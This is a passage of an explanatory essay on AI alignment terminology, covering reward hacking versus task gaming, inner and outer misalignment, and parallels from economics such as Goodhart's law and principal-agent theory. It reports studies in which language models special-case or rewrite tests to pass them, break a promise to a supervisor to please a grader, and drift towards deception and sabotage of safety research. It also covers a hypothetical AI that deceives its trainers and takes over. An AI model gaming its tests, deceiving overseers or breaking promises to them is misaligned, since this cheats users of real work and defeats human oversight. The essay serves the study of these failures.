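The split is useful mainly if task gaming sometimes arises without misspecified rewards. The best evidence that it can comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), in which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini small programming problems, each with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answer for that particular input. In a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and said it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, it special-cased 28 percent of the time.

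The researchers then built a training set with no cheating. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model as a judge to filter out the remaining hacks. They also checked the results themselves and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They then removed the system prompt that had encouraged cheating and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, a procedure they call re-contextualization. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When they trained on honest answers but kept the system prompt, cheating fell.

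They attribute this to training having reinforced the reasoning as well as the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning in half of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function. Training without the system prompt taught the model to think about tests this way when nobody had asked it to.

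The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, re-contextualized training left more cheating than standard training did, so the effect probably doesn't depend only on hidden patterns that pass between copies of one model. Azarbal and colleagues had not yet trained on the answers with the reasoning removed, which several readers suggested as a more direct test of their explanation. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

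One might object that the labels were perfect only for the final code. If developers also want a model not to plan around the tests, a label based only on the code is itself a misspecified reward. Accepting this objection would keep the old link between cheating and bad rewards, but "misspecified" would then cover rewards that are correct for every final answer. The case does not fit the other family of names either. As Azarbal and colleagues note, goal misgeneralization involves training data that leave the right behaviour on the test data underspecified, whereas here the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

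Two other experiments produced task gaming without reinforcement learning, but neither separates the phenomena as cleanly. In one, Anthropic researchers trained models on documents that said Claude does, or does not, like to reward hack. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites this as a case of reading about cheating leading to cheating, but the researchers measured task gaming and flattery, not performance on a reward used in training. The models might also have imitated the Claude described in the documents. In the other, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and others fine-tuned models on a large set of low-stakes cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that these models went on to cheat in new settings and in some cases did unrelated harmful things. The training involved no flawed reward function, but it taught cheating directly, so the experiment is better evidence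 about how cheating spreads than about how it starts.

The two phenomena coincided in Anthropic's study of November 2025. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, models found cheats that the reward function scored highly. One was to return an object with a rewritten comparison method, so that it counted as equal to whatever answer the test expected. This was task gaming, because the models had been asked for working code, and training rewarded the cheating. According to Rogero, learning to cheat also greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

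| Case | Did a flawed training reward favour the behaviour? | Did the system cheat on a task set in words? |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o-mini trained on honest answers | No, if only the final code counts | Yes |
| Models trained on documents about reward hacking | No | Yes |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | No, but the examples taught cheating | Yes |
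| Anthropic's study of November 2025 | Yes | Yes |

### Models that seek reward

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* acknowledges that one kind of model would blur the distinction it draws. If a model cared about reward for its own sake and could work out how training would score it, getting a high training score would become a task like any other, and flattering the grader would be a way to cheat at it. The author knew of no such "reward seeker" and saw no reason for the shared terminology to account for one.

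Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, have since looked for reward-seeking in o3. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that follows either will behave the same way. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences.

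The documents need to contrast the parties' preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preferences, and models tended to infer that others agreed with it. For example, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a fictional EU law requiring a certain style, the model inferred that the leadership supported the law.

Let *R*(*G*_*f*, *D*_¬*f*) be how often a model shows feature *f* when it believes that the grader *G* wants *f* and the developers *D* want the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

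Δ_*f* = logit *R*(*G*_*f*, *D*_¬*f*) − logit *R*(*G*_¬*f*, *D*_*f*),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure from flattening out when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an o3 training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and the fictional law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

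In the most striking result, from a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool before it could get the access it needed for a programming task. It could not finish the task without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they had taught it the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. By the formula above, the gap is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

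Whether this refutes the post depends on the definition. The post's definition covers only models that value reward as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues also count models that please their grader to protect some other goal, and they extend "grader" to include tests and monitors outside training. Their method can't distinguish these motives. All the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Still, it is harder to claim now than when the post was written that no known model blurs the line between exploiting a reward and gaming a task.

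Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without representing a grader, so Højmark and colleagues don't count it as reward-seeking. A language model might also learn one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without learning to pursue graders' preferences in general. But the two may be causally connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two openly available models on programming tasks until they learned to alter the test files. On one style of code, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents about graders never mentioned altering test files, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned something broader than a trick.

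### When a distinction changes the repair

Suppose an engineer finds that a model deletes unit tests. If training rewarded this, the obvious fix is to stop rewarding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides even this case in two. Designers have to change what they reward if the scoring rule favours the wrong behaviour, but they have to repair the environment if the rule is reasonable and a bug lets the agent get around it. The boundary is fuzzy because the rule and the environment together define the task.

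Neither repair would have helped GPT-4o-mini, whose training rewarded no cheating. Azarbal and others have proposed changing the prompts instead. Their method generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then reinforces them as responses to prompts that are more tolerant of it, roughly the reverse of the experiment that produced the cheating. In Anthropic's "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is less likely to learn deception and sabotage as well. Rogero reports that researchers poorly understand why this works and have found gaps in the method. An engineer who calls every case "reward hacking" could spend a long time closing loopholes when the prompts are the problem. *Steering RL Training* provides a useful check by comparing each intervention with a model trained in an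 environment that has no loophole. Any cheating that remains in that model needs an explanation other than a loophole.

A reward-seeker needs a different remedy. The coin agent improved once training included levels that separated the coin from the wall, but no training example can separate the grader's approval from the reward, because the grader gives the reward. A model that predicts the grader correctly will score well however varied the examples are, and training against its bad behaviour may only teach it what graders check. Højmark and colleagues offer a way to measure the problem and hope that others will find ways to reduce it.

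The distinction also matters for counting failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four mechanisms called reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment where the code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. It warns against pooling them into one rate. Such a rate could fall merely because developers had protected their test files.

Other disputes have so far been about wording. Harry needs his tests back whether o3's behavior is called reward hacking, specification gaming or ignoring the user, and OpenAI cannot learn from the label alone how the habit arose. Nobody has shown that researchers would run different experiments if they said "malgeneralization" instead of "misgeneralization". Rogero applies "reward hack" even to an image classifier that was trained without reinforcement learning and learned to detect pneumonia partly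 by recognizing which hospital had taken an X-ray. Højmark and colleagues mention the same classifier alongside the coin agent, as a system that gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Under either description, the natural fix is to train it on X-rays in which the hospital does not help predict whether the patient has pneumonia. Soares's two systems would need different fixes, but nobody has a fix for either yet, so his distinction can guide research but engineers cannot yet act on it.

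## The view that failures cannot be sorted into inner and outer

People who want to merge the names and people who want to keep them separate mostly agree that a failure starts either in the objective or in what the system learned from it. Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, came to doubt that anyone can usually tell which. In January 2023 he advised researchers not to classify arbitrary failures as outer or inner. If he is right, a shared glossary would resolve little of the disagreement, because people could agree on a name for each category and still disagree about which category a case belongs in.

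### A quiz about pull requests

Part of Shah's evidence was a quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell the system what they want and check whether each pull request is useful. If it is, they merge it into the program and the system earns a reward. The programmers judge correctly throughout training. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

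In a second description, the system had also noticed during training that it was being trained. It wrote useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked "10+" full-time alignment researchers whether each description was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. A majority called the first outer, and almost everyone called the second inner. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the second description is the first with more detail. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a system behaving as in the first description was deceiving its trainers as in the second. If deception makes the case inner, the chance that the first case is outer is at most 60 percent, and "ambiguous" would be a better answer. Answering "outer" makes sense only for someone who thinks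 deception very unlikely, and Shah guessed that few of the researchers did. He thought it plausible that they had assumed the first description left out nothing important, but he bet against it, because stories about AI systems' behaviour usually leave out their internal reasoning, which nobody understands.

He guessed that people respond to how a story is worded. They say "outer" if it is about the training process and "inner" if it is about what the trained model is thinking. In most failures, the training process produced a bad model and that model's thinking led to harm, so this habit can't sort them.

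The quiz is weak evidence. Shah gave no exact counts, and the researchers answered quickly and changed their minds fairly quickly after further discussion. He was much less confident that they would be confused if they had time to think. At most, the quiz shows that quick intuitions about these words are unreliable. It does not test whether a careful definition would do better. Shah tried three such definitions.

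### Three ways to sort a failure

The first way to sort failures is to compare objectives. A failure is outer if the ideal and design objectives differ, and inner if the design and revealed objectives differ. But the design objective of the pull-request system could be either how useful a programmer judges a pull request to be or the chance that a programmer merges it. The two were the same in training. On the farm, useless pull requests score badly on usefulness and very well on the chance of being merged, so the failure is inner on the first reading and outer on the second. Choosing between the readings means deciding what reward the system would have received for a forced merge, and nobody decided that. CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because its reward is a program that gives reward for reaching the coin wherever the coin is.

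One of Shah's readers replied that developers can often find out what the reward would have been by asking the human judges or running the reward model on the new case. The reader objected instead that a reward the system never received had no effect on what it learned, so it is an odd basis for classifying the failure. Shah agreed. The discussion of the LessWrong post *Refactoring alignment attempt 2* includes the same point about loss functions, that only their behaviour on the training distribution can influence the result.

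The case can also be classified either way because the system's job sounds narrow. For a coding tool, "reward useful pull requests" seems like a complete objective, and it seems the system should learn on its own not to kidnap people. But for an AI capable of building farms, an objective that doesn't penalize kidnapping is plainly incomplete. The label therefore depends on how much of the desired behavior one expects the reward to specify.

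Shah's second method avoids hypothetical situations by using only the feedback the system actually received in training. The failure is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the system still behaved badly later. This helps developers choose a repair, since they can fix the feedback in the first case and vary the training data in the second. One reader pointed out that the method doesn't cover a system that causes a catastrophe during training, with good feedback and no distribution shift. Shah replied by counting everything before the system starts to carry out its plan as training and everything after as the test.

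The harder problem is that "good feedback" can mean two things. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, the failures in both versions of the quiz are inner. If it means rewarding good outputs that the system chose for good reasons, the first failure is ambiguous and the second is outer, which is the opposite of what almost everyone answered. The second is outer because the programmers rewarded pull requests that the system wrote to deceive them.

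The third method is for cases where the feedback was slightly wrong and the system also generalized badly. It classifies the failure by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were the primary cause. Shah thought this was an improvement for intuitive purposes but hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause.

### Ngo's framings

The idea of looking for a primary cause came from Ngo, whose *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers three and a half definitions. The first is based only on behaviour. It applies when a policy that earned high reward in training does something competent but unwanted in a new environment, without being retrained. The failure is outer if the original reward function would score this behaviour highly and inner if it would score it poorly. This requires a reward function that still makes sense in the new environment. The test therefore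 works worst for the systems that worry Ngo most, those that stay competent in environments very unlike their training, because even human judges could extend the old reward to such environments in several reasonable ways.

The inner/outer distinction also doesn't clearly classify reward tampering, where a policy gets high reward although an untampered reward function would have given it very little. Krakovna and colleagues put tampering in one category and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* puts it in the other. Ngo thought neither seemed quite right and put it in a third.

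The half-step, which he calls Framing 1.5, is about causes. Rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would be enough, and clearly inner if the policy's inductive biases are so strong that hardly any change would help. As techniques improve, the same mistake by the same system can move from one category to the other. Rewards currently depend on what a policy does, but if developers learn to base them on its internal activity too, more failures will count as outer. Ngo welcomes this, because a failure that better rewards could prevent is easier to work on.

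In framing 2, Ngo defines goals as representations inside the network of outcomes, which correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. He mentions that DeepMind found a neuron in an agent trained to play the video game Quake III that became active when the agent's flag was taken. Under this framing, a policy without any such goals would be neither aligned nor misaligned. Framing 3 is for systems that keep learning after deployment, and it classes a failure as outer if better feedback could have changed the system's goals in time. Ngo asks whether that should include goals that take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training steps to change, and replies that the spectrum is useful without a boundary. He encourages researchers to switch between framings, which is sensible advice for thinking about how a system might go wrong but doesn't help someone who has to label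 a failure as inner or outer.

### Birth control and masturbation

Researchers can also agree about everything that happened in a case and still put it on opposite sides. John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, illustrates this with evolution, which "trained" humans for reproductive fitness in their ancestral environment. There were no birth control pills in that environment, so a willingness to use them did no harm, and evolution had no reason to remove it. Wentworth calls birth control an outer failure, because fitness in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. Masturbation was possible all along. It presumably wasted a little reproductive effort, and Wentworth thinks a more thorough optimizer would have got rid of it, so he calls it an inner failure. (One reader doubted the biology, since sperm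 cells have a limited lifespan and discarding old ones might even be useful.)

The general argument is short. Let *r*_t be the reward at step *t*. The best policy by the standard of training is

π* = argmax_π E[Σ_t *r*_t],

where the expectation E is an average over the training distribution. The objective is outer aligned if π* does what people want. Now suppose training produces a policy π that doesn't. If π is optimal, the objective itself favoured an unwanted policy, which is an outer failure. If π is not optimal, training stopped short of the best policy. So once outer alignment holds, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization. Several policies may tie for best, as running to the coin and running to the end of the level do in CoinRun, and Wentworth requires all of them to behave well after deployment.

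Ngo objected in the comments that no training environment is identical to the real world, so in practice this definition would make every problem an outer one. He added that Christiano, Hubinger and Mikulik had all described inner misalignment as appearing when a system leaves its training distribution. Wentworth replied that designers can aim for methods that cope with the distribution shifts they care about, and that he was drawing out what other people's definitions implied. Wentworth had taken his definition of outer alignment from Hubinger.

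Hubinger replied that he meant the infinite data in his definition to include everything the system encounters after deployment. Wentworth doubted that this would keep generalization out of the definition. A system that predicts cancer from MRI scans might have so much data that identical scans appear many times. Some of these will come from patients with cancer and some from patients without it, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. The system can only give the more common answer, which may differ between the training hospitals and later ones. The right answer therefore depends on the mix of cases, even with unlimited data.

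The two also disagree about a system that behaves well only until deployment. Wentworth holds that, given perfect optimization, this is always an outer failure. Hubinger holds in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) that it is never an outer failure, and that it is an inner failure if the system is a mesa-optimizer. In the comments on that post, he granted that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that in such situations "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept".

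Wentworth later added a note saying that the others' definitions seemed reasonable, though the names had misled him. Restated in their terms, his argument was that alignment follows from outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts instead from the single gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and proposes to reduce the whole alignment problem to generalization.

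### Five cases under three definitions

Another case from this debate is a system that learns to leave mazes. Every training maze has a green cell just to the left of the exit, and some have other green cells too. The system learns to find a green cell, step to the right, and look for another green cell if it is not yet out. In a maze with no green cell by the exit, it searches forever. In a second version, some of the training mazes lack that green cell, but the developers stop training early because the system does well enough. In both versions, the system is assumed to be a mesa-optimizer.

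The table uses three definitions. Hubinger calls a failure outer if perfect optimization of the objective would give a bad result, and inner if a mesa-optimizer's objective differs from the training objective. Shah, in the broad usage he has favoured, calls a failure outer if the reward encouraged bad behaviour in training, and inner if the system behaves badly when circumstances change. Wentworth calls a failure outer if a policy could do as well as possible in training and still fail later, and inner if training did not reach the best policy.

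| Case | Hubinger | Shah, broad usage | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| CoinRun agent | No answer without knowing whether it searches | Inner | Outer |
| Pull-request system, first description | No answer without a rule for scoring forced merges | Inner if only outputs count; no answer if reasons count too | Outer |
| Maze, green cell by the exit in all training mazes | Inner | Inner | Outer |
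| Maze, green cell missing from some training mazes | Inner | No clear answer | Inner |

The boat is the only example on which all three definitions agree. Even that agreement is uncertain, because Hubinger and Wentworth consider the best possible score, and nobody has shown that going in circles achieves it, though it did score higher than human players.

A small change in training can change Wentworth's label for a failure from outer to inner. If the designers had put the coin somewhere else in 2 percent of the training levels, an agent that always ran past it would no longer have had the best possible training score, so the same mistake would be an inner failure. The two versions of the maze differ in the same way, although the system follows an identical rule in both.

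Where two columns disagree, researchers are using the same words differently and could settle the matter by choosing one usage. The cells without an answer are better evidence against the scheme, but some are more serious than others. Someone who understood the coin agent's network well enough could fill in Hubinger's cell, and his scheme already classes the case as an objective robustness failure. Shah's broad usage has no place for the second maze because the feedback was good and the circumstances didn't change, but a third category for unfinished training would cover it. The pull-request system is a harder case. Even if people knew every detail of its training and internal workings, they would still have to decide how to score a forced merge and whether good feedback should take a system's reasons into account.

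### Turner's objection to the plan

Shah thought the two concepts were useful mainly for structuring a plan to build aligned AI. Developers would decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would act badly. Even for this purpose, he preferred phrases such as "feedback quality" and "data distribution". Paul Christiano also uses the terms mainly for a two-step plan, in which developers first find an objective that captures what humans want well enough and then build a system that has internalized it. Alex Turner (2022) quotes Christiano in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* and argues that this plan is bad.

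Step one requires an objective that stays accurate while a very capable agent searches for its errors. Suppose designers want diamonds, and train an agent to maximize a smart person's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce. If inner alignment succeeds completely, the agent's goal will be a high estimate rather than diamonds, so it will look for plans that fool the person. Turner is 95 percent confident that objectives of this kind will always have such weaknesses. Christiano replied to a draft that the reward need not be exactly right everywhere. He suggested that it could be enough for the reward to correlate with what people want in the situations the agent can reach, as long as the agent can't predict where the correlation fails.

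Step two requires an agent that cares only about the objective, and Turner thinks no such mind has ever been observed. Humans learn partly from reward circuits in their brains, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends is not trying to activate those circuits. Under the plan, his loyalty counts as an inner alignment failure. Turner concludes that human values have only ever arisen through such failures, so developers who try to eliminate them are ruling out the only process known to work.

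He prefers to think of a loss function (the training score that a network learns to reduce) as a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without wanting that for its own sake. The treat doesn't have to "represent" the trainer's goal as long as the dog ends up standing. Hubinger had similarly conceded that "our biggest mistake" in formulating the terminology was to presume that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that pursues it.

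Turner's argument is about plans for solving alignment more than labels for failures. It gives no reason to reclassify the boat or the coin, and he accepts rewarding a chess program simply for winning. He has no finished alternative, since nobody can yet predict in detail which values a given series of rewards will produce, and he considers the evidence from human values only a modest reason to drop the inner/outer division. But if he is right, researchers who try to solve the outer and inner halves separately may have given themselves more work than the original problem required.

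### When the split holds

The two-part scheme is still in official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" to explain misalignment. It illustrates the first with an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. It illustrates the second with the coin agent. Both are easy to classify because researchers could check the feedback against the truth. Shah does not dispute such cases, and he wrote that the boat and the coin can be "cleanly categorized".

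Byrnes goes further and defends the split for a whole class of training methods. In *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a system does or on the state of the world, and never on what the system is thinking. Almost every reward in the reinforcement learning literature is behaviorist. With such rewards, one can check whether training ever rewarded the system for doing something its programmers did not want. Byrnes found no such reward in either version of the quiz, so he called both inner.

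Shah recognized this as his own second method, with good feedback defined as rewarding the right action whatever the reasons for it. He accepted that it was clear, but thought it would rarely be useful, because most failures are a complicated mix. It doesn't settle how many mistaken rewards make a failure outer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a mixed case, in which models learned to flatter users for reward and then occasionally tampered with their reward code. Byrnes's rule identifies the rewards for flattery as bad, but it doesn't determine how much of the tampering to blame on them.

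Byrnes also points out a limit to this defence. Developers might use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to reward or penalize a system for what it is thinking. The distinction between outer and inner then sometimes breaks down, because a hidden plan to deceive is both something the system learned and something the reward should have penalized. The distinction is therefore clearest under behaviorist rewards, which Byrnes believes will lead to badly misaligned AI. He thinks the only hope is to use rewards that take account of the system's thoughts.

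Byrnes describes a dilemma that arises even with behaviorist rewards. In the designs he studies, a learned value function estimates how much reward each plan will bring, and inner alignment means that these estimates are accurate. If they are perfectly accurate, the system will place a very high value on a plan to hack into the reward system and set the reward to infinity. If they are not, the system is inner misaligned by definition. Making the system value such a plan more highly would improve its inner alignment, but no designer would want that change. Byrnes still calls the distinction between inner and outer alignment "an excellent starting point", but here he sets it aside and asks only whether a change brings the system's estimates closer to what its designers intended.

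## The view that economics described these failures first

Employers make much the same mistake as OpenAI made with the boat when they pay for whatever is easy to count and then get less of what the firm needs. Social scientists were writing about this mistake decades earlier. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward professors mainly for research. If reward hacking is the same folly, alignment researchers have given new names to something economists could already explain.

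### Goodhart, Campbell and the largest nails

Goodhart's law dates from the same year. The economist Charles Goodhart recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply, and each tended to target the measure of money that had been most stably related to incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on a few observations and no deeper analysis.

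Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart, who worked for the Bank of England, can't have meant that targets are a bad idea in general. The wording also affects how well the law fits AI. Goodhart's explanation, that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control them, doesn't fit CoastRunners, where nobody was reacting to a new policy. Score and progress usually went together when people played, but training led the agent to a lagoon where they did not. Strathern's version covers both cases because it doesn't mention a mechanism.

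The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated a similar law in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. They could corrupt the number by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. The authorities could also give a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, and this corrupted justice as well. Leike and others later drew roughly the same distinction between reward tampering and reward gaming.

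Some of Campbell's other cases would fit easily into Krakovna's list. Soviet factories made their largest nails when planners measured output by weight, and their smallest when planners counted nails. In Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to pupils' test scores. They taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test and argued that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal.

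### Ten hours of work

These laws describe a pattern but don't explain when to expect it, and economists have a theory that does. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), whose interests differ and whose actions the principal can't fully observe. Most early models gave the agent a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents with several tasks, some harder to measure than others. They began with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, and mentioned a teacher in South Carolina who had given students the answers to improve her performance rating.

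Their first proposition concerns a building contractor. For example, suppose the contractor is content to work 10 hours in any case and does not care how they are divided between two tasks, finishing on time and attending to detail. The homeowner can measure only the first. The job's value is the number of hours spent on one task multiplied by the number spent on the other.

| Pay | Hours on the measured task | Hours on the unmeasured task | Value to the homeowner |
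|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Any bonus for the measured task | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Any penalty for the measured task | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On a fixed wage, the contractor does not care how the time is divided and so is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. With even a tiny bonus, the contractor spends all 10 hours on the measured task. A larger bonus might persuade the contractor to work an eleventh hour, but the job would still be worth nothing. The homeowner therefore does best to pay no bonus, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

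The result depends on the unmeasured task being essential. If the value were the sum of the hours instead of their product, every division would be worth 10 and a bonus would do no harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for less extreme cases. If the agent does not mind risk and still spends some time on both tasks, the best bonus for an hour of the measured task is

bonus = B₁ − *k*B₂,

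where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours the agent gives up for each extra measured hour. Suppose an hour of teaching basic skills is worth 4 and an hour of teaching creative thinking is worth 6. If each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus is 4 − 3 = 1. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is −2, so the school should discourage the activity it can measure.

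The contractor example matches the boat closely:

| Multitask model | CoastRunners |
|---|---|
| Principal | OpenAI's researchers |
| Agent | The program that steers the boat |
| Ten hours to divide | Limited time in each game |
| Measured task | Hitting targets |
| Unmeasured task | Getting around the course |
| Bonus | Reward |
| Value falls from 25 to 0 | The boat circles in the lagoon instead of racing |

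The fixed wage is missing from this table because it has no good counterpart. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does gives training nothing to reinforce, so an untrained network, which has no prior tendency to follow instructions, would keep acting more or less at random. A language model that already follows instructions is more like the contractor. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to leave it as it is, or to train it only lightly on the measurable part of its job.

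The principal in the model also knows everything the agent might do. A homeowner who understood the contractor's options would never offer the harmful bonus, so the model explains why sensible employers often pay salaries. OpenAI, by contrast, rewarded its boat-racing agent for points because nobody had foreseen that the boat could score them by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

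### Contracts with gaps

The economics of incomplete contracts deals more directly with things nobody thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied it to reward functions, with the boat as its first example. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, but people can almost never write one. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" looks complete, but the parties probably do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

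Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for faulty rewards. People who draft contracts or design rewards can't foresee every contingency, and both drafting and engineering are expensive. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify whether anyone had kept them, just as some rewards are useless because nobody knows how to train a system on them. The parties to a contract may also leave a gap on purpose and renegotiate later, as designers do when they plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they use "misalignment" as a general name for many problems that AI researchers name separately.

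Some of the economic advice applies well to AI. If designers can reward a self-driving car for speed but have only an unreliable way to reward it for cooperating with other drivers, they may need to reward speed less than they could. Other advice restates the problem. Economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of each decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function, which alignment researchers don't know how to do.

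Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward does not mention vases. A human mover walks around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom supply the missing term and give the mover a reason to follow it, since a mover who ignored it might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their reward functions. METR's tests of o3 suggest that knowing the norms is not enough, because the model could supply the missing term and still cheated.

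### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later turned the analogy into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe a world by a list of attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. A robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

In their example, a platform that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values and assuming that no attribute can fall below 0.

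| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and utility rise together, because the platform starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint the proxy keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level. Designers who looked only at the first half would have good evidence that their proxy tracks utility.

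Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. The minimum may be tolerable, but their second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set, so that no attribute can grow or shrink forever while utility stays at or above that level. Then optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this is not guaranteed for every incomplete proxy.

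The theorem therefore concerns unlimited optimization of a fixed proxy. The contractor in the earlier example could waste only 10 hours, but the robot in the theorem continues until it can't increase the proxy any further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by revising the proxy at regular intervals, much as parties to an incomplete contract renegotiate.

### Borrowing and credit

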